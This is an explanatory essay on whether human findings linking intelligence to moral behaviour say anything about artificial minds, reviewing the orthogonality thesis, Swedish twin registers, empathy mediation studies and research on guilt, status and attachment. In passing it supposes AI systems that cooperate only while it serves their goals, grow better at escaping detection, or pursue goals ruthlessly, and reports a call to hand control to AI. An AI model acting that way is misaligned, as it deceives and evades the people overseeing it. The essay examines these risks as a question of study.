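# Shared human motives and what intelligence–morality studies can show about other minds

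## The argument and its terms

Many people expect clever people to be a little kinder, more honest and less prone to crime than others, and so expect a machine much cleverer than any person to behave better still. Psychology gives some support to the claim about people, at least for particular kinds of conduct. People who score high on cognitive tests receive fewer criminal convictions than others, and some studies report that they give more to charity. But the claim about machines extends a finding about humans to something that is not human. Nearly everyone in those studies has some capacity for empathy and guilt, cares to some degree what others think, and feels attached to particular people. Intelligence may improve human conduct only because it works alongside these motives. If so, studies of humans cannot show what intelligence does in a mind that lacks them, whether animal, alien or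 artificial.

The objection is that studies of humans give no grounds for expecting clever machines to behave well. Someone can accept this without believing that the machines would behave badly. The objection applies equally to anyone who finds no link between intelligence and kindness in humans and concludes that the two are unrelated in every possible mind.

### How people reason from intelligence to goodness

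*Solace*, an essay on superintelligent machines, concludes that goodness rises with intelligence in general and that the same pattern is now appearing in language models. It cites Miraca Gross's 1993 work on Australian children of one-in-ten-thousand ability, who did extraordinarily well on the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire about moral dilemmas. Gross also saw in them a concern for equity and social justice. The test measures how people reason about dilemmas, so even for the children it is weak evidence about conduct. Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, goes further in an interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, published as a transcript by The Singju Post. He expects a period of dystopia, followed by a complete handover of control to AI that will be "our salvation".

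*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies of this habit, all preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed their plans before collecting data. It gives a total of 3,895 participants, mainly British, though the sample sizes it lists for each study add up to 3,913. In one study, participants read about either a hypothetical system called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. The text said that experts had found the agent to be extremely high or very low in intelligence. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the highly intelligent agent as more moral, whether it was the man or the machine. The description of intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained. In a companion study, Tom became superhumanly intelligent by taking a pill, and OmegaAI through a breakthrough in machine learning. Ratings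 of morality rose again, more for the machine than for Tom.

"Moral" is a loose word, and a participant who called a more intelligent system more moral might have meant only that it knows more about moral norms and can better predict who will get hurt, which is presumably true. Myers and Everett therefore split morality into two parts. Moral competence covered understanding norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act was right or wrong. Moral motivation covered concern to avoid harm, willingness to help, and commitment to fairness. They also told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent had, a definition that implies nothing about what those goals are.

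Participants still inferred better motives when the agent became more intelligent. Their ratings of its moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for the machine and 0.56 for the man. In the last study, participants were asked directly how much the boost would change each trait. They expected most of the change to be in competence, but they also expected a large gain in motivation (0.92 standard deviations for the machine, 0.89 for the man).

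The participants read short descriptions that told them almost nothing about the agent except its intelligence, and they had no stake in the answer, which limits what the findings can show. Myers and Everett doubt that a simple halo effect (one good trait colouring the judgement of all the others) explains the pattern, because a gain in morality raised rated intelligence more than a gain in intelligence raised rated morality, and because the effects differed between man and machine. They also report that in earlier research on people with neurotechnological enhancements, observers took superhuman cognitive ability as a sign of immorality. In the last study, participants expected the boost in intelligence to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous, though the results on danger varied from study to study. The studies consistently found that participants took greater intelligence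 as a sign of better motives, at least as readily for a machine as for a man.

Judging a machine's morality by its intelligence would be reasonable if whatever connects the two in humans also connected them in machines. Myers and Everett think it may well not, since a machine's motives may be nothing like ours. Testing that suspicion requires some definitions.

### Intelligence, goals and motives

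*Intelligence* here means the general ability to learn, reason and solve problems. The human studies measure it with cognitive tests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The two meanings overlap, but the difference matters because a test score ranks people within the human range, while worries about AI concern planning ability that may lie far outside it. Extending a human correlation that far would be risky even if social motives played no part.

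*Moral behaviour* is conduct that benefits others or avoids harming them, as a study measures it: a donation, a vote, a cooperative move in a game, a clean criminal record. The definition does not depend on the reasons for the conduct. A shopkeeper who gives correct change because cheats lose customers counts the same as one who would be ashamed to cheat.

Those shopkeepers differ in their final goals. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. A *social motive* is a drive that makes other people's welfare, opinion or company matter to an agent for its own sake. The four that matter here are empathy, guilt, concern for status, and attachment. Wanting admiration is hardly a virtue, but a person who wants it for its own sake has a standing reason to act in ways that others approve of, and much decent conduct may rest on that. A politician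 who wants applause only because it wins votes lacks concern for status in this sense.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the standard statement of how intelligence and goals relate. His *orthogonality thesis* is that they are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". In principle, "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with "more or less any final goal". He allows some exceptions. A system with very little intelligence may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

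The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are common or which ones engineers are likely to build. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent system a goal of one's choice might be hard in practice. A correlation between intelligence and kindness among humans therefore does not contradict the thesis, as Myers and Everett also point out, and a correlation of zero would not prove it. Some critics find so modest a thesis uninteresting, but it does rule out the idea behind the everyday inference, that a sufficiently clever machine must turn out kind whatever its makers do.

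Earlier in the same paper, Bostrom explains that he does not trust the human case because human minds form "a small and fairly tight cluster" among all possible minds. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, seem very different to us, yet their brains would look almost the same. An intelligent alien from a social species might share some of our concerns because it evolved as we did. It might be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake, "not even to the slightest degree". It could still behave well for a while. Bostrom imagines a system that wants only to calculate the digits of pi and cooperates with people only as long as doing so yields more digits. Its conduct would count as moral behaviour on the definition above, even though it had no social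 motive.

### The argument, step by step

1. Nearly all humans share certain social motives: empathy, guilt, concern for status, and attachment.
2. Studies of intelligence and moral behaviour compare humans with other humans.
3. The effect of intelligence on conduct may depend on those motives.
4. So the studies cannot show what intelligence does to conduct in a mind without them.
5. Some artificial minds may lack them.

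In the argument, intelligence is like a fertiliser and the social motives are like water. If an agronomist tests a fertiliser only on well-watered fields, the trial cannot show how much of the harvest depends on water or what the fertiliser would do in a drought, even though water may be essential to the result. Water is then a *hidden constant*, a factor that affects the result but hardly varies among the things studied. If the fertiliser works only where there is water, the two have an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other.

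People outside academic philosophy have reached similar conclusions. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls morality an evolutionary adaptation, shaped by biological and social pressures, and expects artificial general intelligence to come from engineering under commercial competition instead. This is a stronger claim than the five steps because it predicts what such machines will care about, whereas the five steps require only that nobody can infer this from human data.

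Objections are just as easy to find. In one online debate over whether the orthogonality thesis holds even among humans, a participant cited psychological findings that general cognitive ability has little to do with how compassionate people are, but that courts convict more intelligent people less often. Others doubted that convictions measure conduct. A clever offender may be better at escaping the police, and a clever person can usually earn enough to have less need to steal. A parent reported that the children in a gifted class were much nicer to each other than those in an ordinary one, and someone replied that the stereotype they usually heard was of clever people being mean. One participant set all of this aside, combining steps 2 and 4 of the argument: humans occupy such a tiny region among possible minds that a correlation within it reflects how humans happen to be spread there and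 is little evidence about other minds.

The exchange on crime came closest to the central issue. A critic complained that people who worry about AI had not engaged with criminology, where higher IQ goes with less violence and antisocial behaviour. A defender of the thesis replied that large rockets blow up less often than small ones, but nobody would board a rocket a hundred times the size of a Saturn V because of that trend. The critic had a good answer. Large rockets are safer because their makers spend more on testing them, and nobody had offered a comparable reason why more intelligent people should be safer. This left open why intelligence and goals seem to be linked in humans if they are independent in machines.

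It is fair to ask why intelligence and moral behavior are correlated in humans, and social motives are one possible explanation. A person who already dislikes hurting others and fears disgrace will presumably do less harm the better they can foresee the harm and the disgrace. Other explanations include that more intelligent people have better-paid alternatives to crime, or that they are better at not getting caught. Neither gives much reason to expect intelligent machines to behave well. A machine with no use for a salary has no reason to prefer honest work, and a machine that became better at escaping detection as it became more intelligent would be more worrying. So the human correlation might not carry over to machines even if the explanation based on empathy and guilt is wrong. But that explanation must be at least partly right for a lack of social motives to be the reason.

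### Where the steps could fail

Step 1 is that nearly all humans share the motives. "How empathy, guilt, status concern and attachment work" describes these motives, and "Why nearly all humans share these motives" explains how they became so widespread. Step 1 is limited to "nearly all" humans because some people have very little empathy or guilt. These people can take the same intelligence tests as everyone else, which allows a partial check on the argument using only humans (see "Intelligence in people with weak empathy and guilt").

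Step 2, that the studies compare only humans, seems true of the research people usually cite (see "What studies of intelligence and moral behaviour find"). Including animals allows a wider comparison, but their intelligence and helping are harder to measure (see "Intelligence and helping in other species").

Step 3 makes only the modest claim that the effect of intelligence *may* depend on social motives. If it does not, the human findings could carry over to other minds. That could happen if understanding right and wrong were enough to motivate a mind, with or without empathy (see "Whether moral understanding is enough to motivate"). The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* raises a different challenge. It accepts that intelligence does not guarantee human values but rejects the assumption that "a dumb target is stable under open-ended reflection". On this view, a mind's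 values shift as its thinking improves, so intelligence would do more than serve the mind's original goals. That may be true, but it takes a further argument to show that values would shift towards kindness.

Step 4 is the statistical claim that human studies cannot show what effect intelligence would have without the motives. It holds fully only if the motives do not vary at all. The more they vary, the more the data can show about that effect (see "How a shared motive limits what the data can show").

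Step 5 says that some artificial minds may lack the shared human motives. For the argument to matter in practice, this has to be probable as well as possible. The essay *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* objects that the literature on AI risk establishes only that strange motives are conceivable, then draws conclusions as if they were likely enough to worry about. The objection has force, since Bostrom himself describes one kind of machine, a close software copy of a human brain, that might inherit human motives from its original. Today's language models are not such copies, but their developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing and then adjust their behaviour to suit human preferences. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes the resulting disagreement. One camp expects powerful future systems to pursue their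 goals ruthlessly. The other replies that neither humans nor current language models behave like that, and the first camp answers that the future need not resemble the present. If the first four steps are sound, human data cannot settle this. Evidence would have to come from the AI systems themselves, from what motives training gives them and how their conduct changes as they grow more capable (see "Whether AI systems acquire human motives in training" and "How cooperation changes as AI systems become more capable").

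## What studies of intelligence and moral behaviour find

The strongest evidence that more intelligent people do more for others comes from Swedish government records. For decades, Sweden required young men to enlist for military service at 18 or 19, and the army gave them a cognitive test at enlistment. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, the economists Elinder and Erixson (2025) linked those scores to the same people's behaviour many years later. Their 1.2 million subjects include nearly every Swedish man born between 1951 and 1979, and about 3,000 women who enlisted voluntarily.

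The test had logical, verbal, spatial and technical parts and was scored from 1 (an IQ below 76) to 9 (an IQ above 126). The men had a reason to try, since higher scores led to more attractive postings. To measure conduct, Elinder and Erixson used three public registers. Tax records showed who had made at least one gift of 200 kronor (about $20) or more to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015. Electoral rolls showed who had voted in the 2009 election to the European Parliament, when turnout was 45.5%. The vehicle register showed whose household had owned a car that ran on ethanol, gas, biodiesel or electricity.

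Men who scored one standard deviation (15 IQ points) higher were, in relative terms, 40% more likely to give to charity, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to have an eco-friendly car. In the working paper that preceded the article, where the percentages are almost the same, Elinder and Erixson put the absolute differences at 7.1 percentage points for giving, 12.8 for voting and only 1.7 for cars. Giving and voting rose at every step of the scale, and men with the top score were more than five times as likely to donate as men with the bottom one. The women showed similar patterns for giving and voting but no clear one for cars.

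Gifts totalling 2,000 kronor or more earned a tax reduction, but better knowledge of the tax system probably doesn't explain the link between intelligence and donating. Charities reported the gifts, so donors only had to supply an identity number, and donations didn't cluster at the 2,000 kronor threshold. The choice of deeds is a more serious limitation. All three benefit strangers at a distance and favour people who follow public affairs. Elinder and Erixson accept that less intelligent people may be just as helpful in other ways, such as volunteering, and registers don't record informal help such as sitting with a sick neighbour.

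### Comparing twin brothers

Clever children tend to have clever parents, and often grow up in better-off homes and neighbourhoods. If such homes also teach children to give and vote, intelligence and generosity will go together even if neither affects the other. Elinder and Erixson therefore compared twin brothers, using a regression of this form:

*y* = α + β*C* + γ*P* + δ + ε

Here *y* is the conduct (such as giving or not), *C* is the man's cognitive score, *P* is a personality score from his enlistment and ε is the unexplained remainder. The term δ takes one value for each pair of twins, so it accounts for everything the brothers share, and only differences between them affect β, the estimate for intelligence. There were enough such differences to estimate β, since the brothers' cognitive scores differed by at least one point out of nine in 70% of pairs and by more than a standard deviation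 in 30%.

The association shrank but remained when twin brothers were compared with each other. In the working paper, which used 5,890 pairs, one standard deviation of ability was associated with a 4.7-point rise in giving and a 4.8-point rise in voting within pairs. The published article has 5,786 pairs, and according to Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, the twin comparison removes about half of the original association. In the working paper, giving kept about three-fifths of its association with ability, while voting kept less than two-fifths. The result for cars is weak, since it was barely statistically significant in the working paper and not significant in the published version. Uppsala University's press announcement, *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society*, still lists environmentally conscious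 choices among the links that held up.

Elinder and Erixson counted two men as twins if they had the same biological parents and the same quarter of birth. The registers did not record whether twins were identical or fraternal, so the sample mixes identical twins with fraternal ones, who are no more alike genetically than ordinary brothers. A gene that made one fraternal twin both more intelligent and more generous than the other would still show up as an effect of intelligence. This is plausible because generosity appears to be partly heritable. Ando and Kawamoto (2021), in *Genetic and Environmental Structure of Altruism Characterized by Recipients*, studied 461 pairs of adult Japanese twins and attributed 51% of the variation in self-reported altruism to genes and none to the home the twins shared. *Learning to give*, a comparison of siblings in Wisconsin, does find that the shared environment,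 as well as genes, contributes to the link between education and prosocial behaviour. Both studies find that genes matter, and the Swedish design removes only some of their influence.

The personality score came from a psychological assessment of emotional stability, sociability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. It predicted none of the three behaviours once ability and family were accounted for. Elinder and Erixson then also controlled for education, income, marriage and children. In the working paper these made little difference. In the published version, Petrova reports, education explains part of the link but income does not, contrary to the assumption that intelligent people give more because they can afford to.

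Ability varied over almost the whole human range in this study, and the twin comparison held family background fixed. Empathy and guilt must have varied too, but they weren't measured. Elinder and Erixson say that they would have liked such data but that Swedish registers contain none. Some of the 1.2 million people presumably felt very little for others, but they can't be identified from the registers. Studies that do measure such traits mostly concern offending (see "Intelligence in people with weak empathy and guilt").

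### Empathy as the route

Smaller studies have measured empathy directly. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?*, gave 518 Chinese undergraduates Raven's matrices, a test of picking the piece that completes a geometric pattern. The students also reported how often they helped family, friends and strangers, and filled in questionnaires on empathy and on moral identity, which is roughly how important being a good person is to someone's self-image. Students who did better on the matrices reported more helping. Empathic concern (feeling for people in trouble), perspective taking (seeing things from other people's side) and moral identity could account for the link.

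A factor that accounts for a link in this way is a *mediator*, something through which a cause has its effect. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals*, give numbers that make the method easy to follow. Among 759 students, intelligence predicted helping with a standardised coefficient of .29, meaning that students one standard deviation higher in intelligence were .29 of a standard deviation higher in reported helping. Guo and colleagues split this in two:

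1. Intelligence predicted empathy (.30).
2. Empathy predicted helping among students of equal intelligence (.28).
3. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through empathy, about .08.
4. The rest, .20, is the direct part, which remains when empathy is held constant.

Empathy thus accounted for a little over a quarter of the total. The direct part may still involve motives, since it would include guilt, concern for status or anything else the questionnaires missed.

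If this analysis is right, it supports the suspicion behind the whole argument. If someone's empathy had no influence on what they did, the coefficient in step 2 would be zero, and so would the product in step 3, however clever the person was. Intelligence would still have its direct effect, whatever that consists of, but no effect through the measured route. Perspective taking complicates this slightly, because working out how things look to someone else is a skill that a con man may be good at. Empathic concern and moral identity, though, are both about what a person cares about.

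The students reported their own empathy and helping at a single point in time, so helping may lead to empathy rather than the other way round. According to *Prosocial Behavior in Adolescence*, helping people gives the young practice in concern for others, and praise for it may lead them to see themselves as caring. The intelligence figures are also oddly similar. In the 2023 sample, matrix scores correlated at .30 with empathy, .29 with helping and .28 with mindfulness (attention to the present moment). Intelligence may be related to all three to the same degree. But the same pattern would appear if some students, who were all earning course credit, hurried through everything, scoring badly on the matrices and giving half-hearted answers to the rest.

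Guo and colleagues also found, contrary to their prediction, that the link between intelligence and helping depended on mindfulness. More intelligent students reported more helping if they were low in mindfulness, but slightly less if they were high in it. Step 3 of the argument requires this kind of interaction, but with a different trait. The evidence for the reversal is weak, because the printed test statistic (−2.20) corresponds to a probability of about 3% under chance, not the less than 0.1% given in the paper. The evidence that the link weakened as mindfulness rose is much stronger.

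Intelligence and empathy both varied in these two studies, but only among university students. A student near the bottom of the empathy scale is less empathic than classmates but still far from having no empathy.

### Caring more or understanding more

The mediation result holds only if more intelligent people tend to be more empathetic, and there is far more evidence on this than the two student samples. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) combined 272 samples, totalling 162,636 people who had taken both an intelligence test and one of four standard personality questionnaires. The table gives the correlations between intelligence and the traits closest to caring about others, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. It also includes openness, meaning curiosity and a taste for ideas, for comparison.

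| Trait | Questionnaire | Correlation with intelligence | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Three Big Five questionnaires combined | .00 | 109,984 |
| Altruism | NEO | −.07 | 28,635 |
| Tender-mindedness | NEO | −.05 | 28,635 |
| Altruism | HEXACO | −.01 | 29,659 |
| Compassion | Big Five Aspect Scales | .10 | 3,044 |
| Compassion | Big Five Inventory–2 | .01 | 1,477 |
| Openness | Three Big Five questionnaires combined | .17 | 112,737 |

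More intelligent people do not, on the whole, describe themselves as kinder. The one clear positive figure, .10 for compassion, comes from about 3,000 people, and the questionnaires with larger samples give figures at or just below zero. This weakens the mediation account. If intelligence predicted empathy at .10 instead of .30, empathy would account for about .03 of the .29 link in the 2023 study instead of .08, and at .01 it would account for almost none. Guo and colleagues used a broader measure of empathy in that study, which included perspective taking and absorption in fiction, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, empathy seems unlikely to explain much of the link if more intelligent people hardly have more of it.

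Self-descriptions may be wrong. People compare themselves with those around them, and intelligent people may have unusually considerate friends, which could lead them to underrate themselves. Modesty does not seem to be the reason, since more intelligent people rated themselves slightly less modest (−.08). People in the meta-analysis differed in how much they said they cared. The questionnaires place people relative to one another and have no zero point at which caring is absent.

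People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to be modestly better at reading other people. Murphy and Hall (2010), in *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity*, combined 38 samples (2,988 people) in which participants judged strangers from photographs, video clips or voices. In one widely used test, they watched short clips of a woman and chose which of two descriptions fitted what she was feeling or trying to convey. These tests have right answers, so nobody could score well just by claiming to be perceptive. The correlation with intelligence was .19. *Introducing the Naturalistic Expression Labeling Task (NELT)* cites a later meta-analysis that also found .19, and reports .37 for its own test, which uses spontaneous expressions instead of posed ones. A meta-analysis of a test in which people judge mental states from photographs of eyes found a correlation of .24, according to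 *The relationship between subconstructs of empathy and general cognitive ability*.

Murphy and Hall did not measure whether participants cared about the people they were watching. They also excluded clinical groups and people with developmental disabilities, so their results cover the ordinary range of skill at reading others and leave out many of the people likely to find it hardest.

Intelligence, then, seems to be more strongly associated with understanding people than with caring about them. *The Aging of the Social Mind* measured how far people shared the feelings of others (affective empathy) and how well they worked out what others were thinking (cognitive empathy), and found no significant correlation between the two among either younger or older adults. The two kinds of empathy are separate in individuals, and a gain in one does not guarantee a gain in the other.

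### Serving motives or building them

On one reading of these findings, intelligence helps people act on motives they already have. Two brothers may care equally about refugees, but the cleverer one is more likely to know which charities are effective and to get round to giving. Elinder's research on COVID-19 vaccination, which protects other people as well as oneself, fits this reading. *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*, his final report on a 2019 research grant, describes a study in which Swedes with higher cognitive scores got vaccinated sooner and in greater numbers, a pattern that held between twin brothers. The gap almost disappeared when people received an appointment already booked for them, so the less intelligent were apparently about as willing to be vaccinated but less likely to book.

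Experimental games also suggest that intelligence helps people pursue their goals, whether or not those goals are kind. Elinder and Erixson list nine laboratory studies of intelligence and generosity, of which four found a negative association, two found none and three found a positive one. One of the four, by Kanazawa and Fontaine, used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate. When people played it only once, the more intelligent betrayed more often. When people play repeatedly, cooperating can earn them more, because the other player can return it. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of repeated games at American colleges in which cooperation rose by 5–8% for every 100 points on a college's average score in the SAT, the admissions test. That comparison is between colleges, not individuals, so it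 is only suggestive. But if intelligent players choose whichever move earns them more, that is much less reassuring than if they were kind.

The other reading is that intelligence helps to build the motives. A child who grasps more quickly what others feel might come to care more about them, and argument might lead someone who reasons well to take strangers seriously. Elinder and Erixson mention the philosopher Peter Singer's proposal that ethical reasoning and generosity arose as side effects of a highly developed intelligence. The mediation studies fit this reading best, as does a survey in which 581 of the Swedish men rated their own altruism. Men who scored one standard deviation higher in ability rated themselves, on average, .15 of a standard deviation more altruistic. Under their agreement with the respondents, Elinder and Erixson could not check these ratings against actual gifts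 and votes.

If intelligence builds motives, school is a natural place for that to happen, since clever children stay there longer and, in the published Swedish analysis, education explains part of the link. Elinder and his colleagues found some reason to doubt this when they studied the Swedish reform of the 1950s and 1960s, which lengthened compulsory schooling and put more weight on forming generous, tolerant citizens. Pupils from the new schools were no more generous, politically active or tolerant than pupils from the old ones. Perhaps the extra years were too few or came too late in childhood. Education may also matter because it teaches people about charities and elections, which would mean it serves motives rather than building them.

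The evidence leans towards the view that intelligence serves social motives rather than building them, mainly because the large personality samples show so little connection between intelligence and caring. It does not rule out building, and comparisons among people who nearly all have these motives to some degree cannot separate the two views (the formal reason is in "How a shared motive limits what the data can show"). The difference matters a great deal for a mind with no social motives. If intelligence only serves motives, more of it would make such a mind better at pursuing whatever else it wanted. If intelligence builds them, the outcome depends on whether it can build them from nothing or only strengthen what a human infant already has. None of these studies followed anyone who started with no social motives.

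## How empathy, guilt, status concern and attachment work

Empathy, guilt, concern for status and attachment grow out of early reactions. Newborns often cry when they hear another baby cry, for example, and before their first birthday most babies protest when one particular person leaves the room. The four motives have different triggers, develop at different ages, and can each lead to bad conduct as well as good.

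### Empathy

Empathy can be cognitive (working out what another person feels or thinks) or affective (feeling something in response). A nurse who notices that a patient is hiding his pain uses cognitive empathy, and so does a blackmailer who works out what his victim dreads most. Knowing what someone feels gives a person reason to help only if they already find the other's pain unwelcome. Affective empathy makes that pain unwelcome, so only affective empathy counts as a motive here.

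A crying child, a friend's account of a diagnosis or a scene in a novel can trigger affective empathy. People feel some of the other person's distress, or a gentler concern, and usually want to give comfort. Toddlers start comforting others in their second year, often by offering whatever comforts them, such as their own teddy bear. They get better at it as cognitive empathy develops, which takes longer. Most children are about four before they understand that someone else can believe something false.

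Evolutionary accounts of empathy usually begin with parental care. Mammals that responded to their young's cries left more descendants, and the same response could then extend to relatives and allies. Catching fear from others has a simpler use, since it may help an animal escape a predator it has not seen.

Empathetic people might help only to end their own discomfort. If so, the other person's welfare would be a means to an end, and empathy would not be a social motive as defined earlier. Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981) tested this possibility in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* Forty-four women students watched what they believed was live video of a student called Elaine receiving electric shocks, and then had the chance to take her place. Some believed that they would have to keep watching if they refused, while others could leave. To raise empathy, the experimenters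 led half of the women to think that Elaine shared their values and interests.

| | Had to keep watching | Could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Thought Elaine was unlike them | 64% took her place | 18% took her place |
| Thought Elaine was like them | 82% took her place | 91% took her place |

The women who felt little in common with Elaine mostly left if they could, as the sceptic predicts. Those who felt close to her helped even when leaving would have ended their discomfort. Each group had only 11 women, so the exact percentages are unreliable, and seeing Elaine as "one of us" may have mattered more than feeling for her. But an easy exit made a large difference among the women who felt little in common with her and none among those who felt close to her, so discomfort alone is a poor explanation.

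Strong feeling can also drive people away. Steven Byrnes, who studies neuroscience for AI safety, compares this to litter in a discussion under his essay *Social drives 2* (2025). Someone may pick up a single piece of rubbish that spoils a corner of a park, but if the ground is covered in it they will probably sit somewhere else. Similarly, a person overwhelmed by a friend's misery may stop visiting.

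### Guilt

People feel guilt when they believe they have harmed someone or let them down. Guilt is unpleasant, keeps their attention on what they did, and makes them want to confess, apologise or make amends.

Shame and fear of punishment are easy to confuse with guilt because one misdeed can cause all three. Suppose a driver scrapes a parked car on an empty street. If she feels guilty, she thinks about the owner and leaves a note. If she feels ashamed, she thinks about what sort of person she must be, and she may drive off because she cannot bear to face anyone. If she only fears punishment, she looks for cameras and relaxes when she finds none. Of the three, guilt favours repair even without witnesses, because the car is still damaged. Most real cases mix the three.

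Signs of guilt appear at around two or three. Toddlers who think they have broken an adult's toy squirm and look away, and by three, children try harder to repair damage they caused than damage they merely saw. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that guilt evolved among creatures that trade favours over a long time. Someone who cheats a partner risks losing all the partner's future help, so they would benefit from a feeling that pushes them to make amends.

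Regan, Williams and Sparling tested the effect of guilt on helping in *Voluntary Expiation of Guilt* (1972). In a shopping centre, a man asked women shoppers to take his photograph, and his camera failed. He let some of them think they had broken it and told the others it was not their fault. Soon afterwards, each shopper came across another woman whose groceries were falling out of a torn bag. Of the shoppers who thought they had broken the camera, 55% told her about the bag, compared with 15% of the others.

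The woman with the torn bag knew nothing about the camera, so the shoppers had no punishment to fear from her. They had not harmed her either, so their help is hard to explain if guilt is only a wish to repair a particular harm. They may have wanted to feel like decent people again, or just to feel better. Guilt seems to involve a person's view of themselves as well as concern for the victim.

### Concern for status

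Status-seeking can mean wanting to be admired or wanting to be feared. A surgeon whose colleagues come to her for advice has prestige, and a gang leader whom everyone obeys has dominance. Both get their way, but only the surgeon depends on other people's good opinion. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes separates a drive to feel liked or admired from a drive to feel feared. Here, concern for status means only the wish for admiration.

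Praise, a smile, a snub or a silence can all trigger the wish for admiration. People feel pride or embarrassment, and they seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they look up to. They are selective about whose opinion counts. Byrnes points out that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. A group can admire almost anything, including honesty, ruthlessness or baggy jeans, so the wish for admiration leads to moral behaviour only when the people someone looks up to admire it. The same wish also leads people to pretend not to know about a problem, take credit for other people's work and tell bosses what they want to hear.

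Children want admiration from a very early age, often when it brings no practical benefit. By about five, they share more and steal less when another child is watching. The usual evolutionary explanation is that people defer to and help those they admire. Byrnes, who disclaims expertise, adds in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that the most admired members of hunter-gatherer groups tended to eat better and have more children.

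Concern for status strongly affects voting, one of the three behaviours in the Swedish study of intelligence. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) reports an experiment with about 180,000 households before a 2006 primary election in Michigan. Turnout was 29.7% among people who received no letter and 31.5% among those who received a letter about civic duty. It was 37.8% among people whose letter listed which members of their household and which of their neighbours had voted in the past, and promised an updated list after the election.

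The letter about neighbours raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points and the appeal to duty by only 1.8, which shows how much good conduct depends on other people knowing about it. Missing a primary has no penalty, so the extra voters probably cared what their neighbours would think. They seem to have wanted to avoid disapproval more than to win admiration, though the experiment cannot separate the two.

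### Attachment

Attachment makes people care about the company and safety of particular others. Separation, or a threat to oneself or the loved person, triggers it. People feel anxious when apart from those they are attached to and calm when with them, and they protect them, sometimes making great sacrifices to do so. In infants, attachment becomes obvious between about six and nine months of age. The evolutionary explanation is that a helpless infant survives by staying close to someone who will look after it.

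Some animals form attachments with very little learning. A baby goose follows whatever suitable object it sees between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. That is nearly always its mother, but Byrnes notes that geese have also followed boots and boxes. Human infants take months to form an attachment, and they need a present, responsive caregiver. Psychologists have evidence of what happens without such care from orphanages that could not provide it.

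The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children adopted from Romania by British families before the age of three and a half. All but 21 had lived in institutions, most under severe deprivation. Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012), in *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees exposed to severe early deprivation*, assessed them at age 15. Parents and teenagers filled in a 24-item questionnaire on callous-unemotional traits (little guilt, little empathy, shallow feeling), which are the emotional part of psychopathy. The researchers used interviews to diagnose conduct disorder, which is persistent and serious misbehaviour.

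Kumsta and his co-authors counted the top fifth of the group as having high traits. Of the teenagers with high traits, 19 of 22 had no conduct disorder by their parents' ratings, and 24 of 25 had none by their own. So a young person can have unusually weak guilt and empathy without being delinquent. In *Emotional difficulties in early adolescence following severe early deprivation*, Colvert, Rutter and colleagues had earlier assessed the adoptees at age 11 and found that their emotional difficulties had increased since they were six but their conduct problems had not.

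Weak guilt and empathy may still matter. Only seven teenagers in the parent-rated analysis had conduct disorder. Three of them were in the group with high callous-unemotional traits, more than twice as many as chance would predict, but with such small numbers the difference was not statistically significant. High parent-rated traits were associated with a diagnosis of persistent defiance. Kumsta and colleagues also cite a large British survey in which about three-quarters of children with high callous-unemotional traits had no conduct disorder but were less helpful to others than their peers. The adopted teenagers' families may also have kept them out of trouble, since the parents had passed an approval process intended to exclude high-risk homes.

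The teenagers with high callous-unemotional traits also had a lower average IQ, 88.7 against 98.2. Severe neglect might both lower test scores and weaken caring, which is another way upbringing could link intelligence and kindness. The evidence is mixed. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) describes another analysis of the same adoptees that found no significant association between these traits and cognitive impairment.

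The adoptee study alone also cannot establish that deprivation caused the traits. Any group has a highest-scoring fifth, even if all its members are kind. The parents' ratings averaged 26, above the 21 that researchers have suggested as a sign of elevated traits, but the teenagers' own ratings averaged 20, below the equivalent threshold of 24. Time spent in an institution did not differ significantly between the high and low groups.

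A randomised trial in Bucharest gives better evidence about cause. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months, and drew names from a hat to decide who would go to trained foster families and who would stay. *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits Following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) gives the results for callous-unemotional traits at age 12. According to Pasalich and colleagues, children who had stayed in usual care were 7.2 times more likely to score above the cut-off for high traits. Average scores did not differ significantly between the groups, though, so the finding depends on the choice of cut-off. The effect was stronger in boys. Among them, how well the caregiver had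 responded to the child's distress at three and a half accounted for the effect, and the caregiver's warmth did not.

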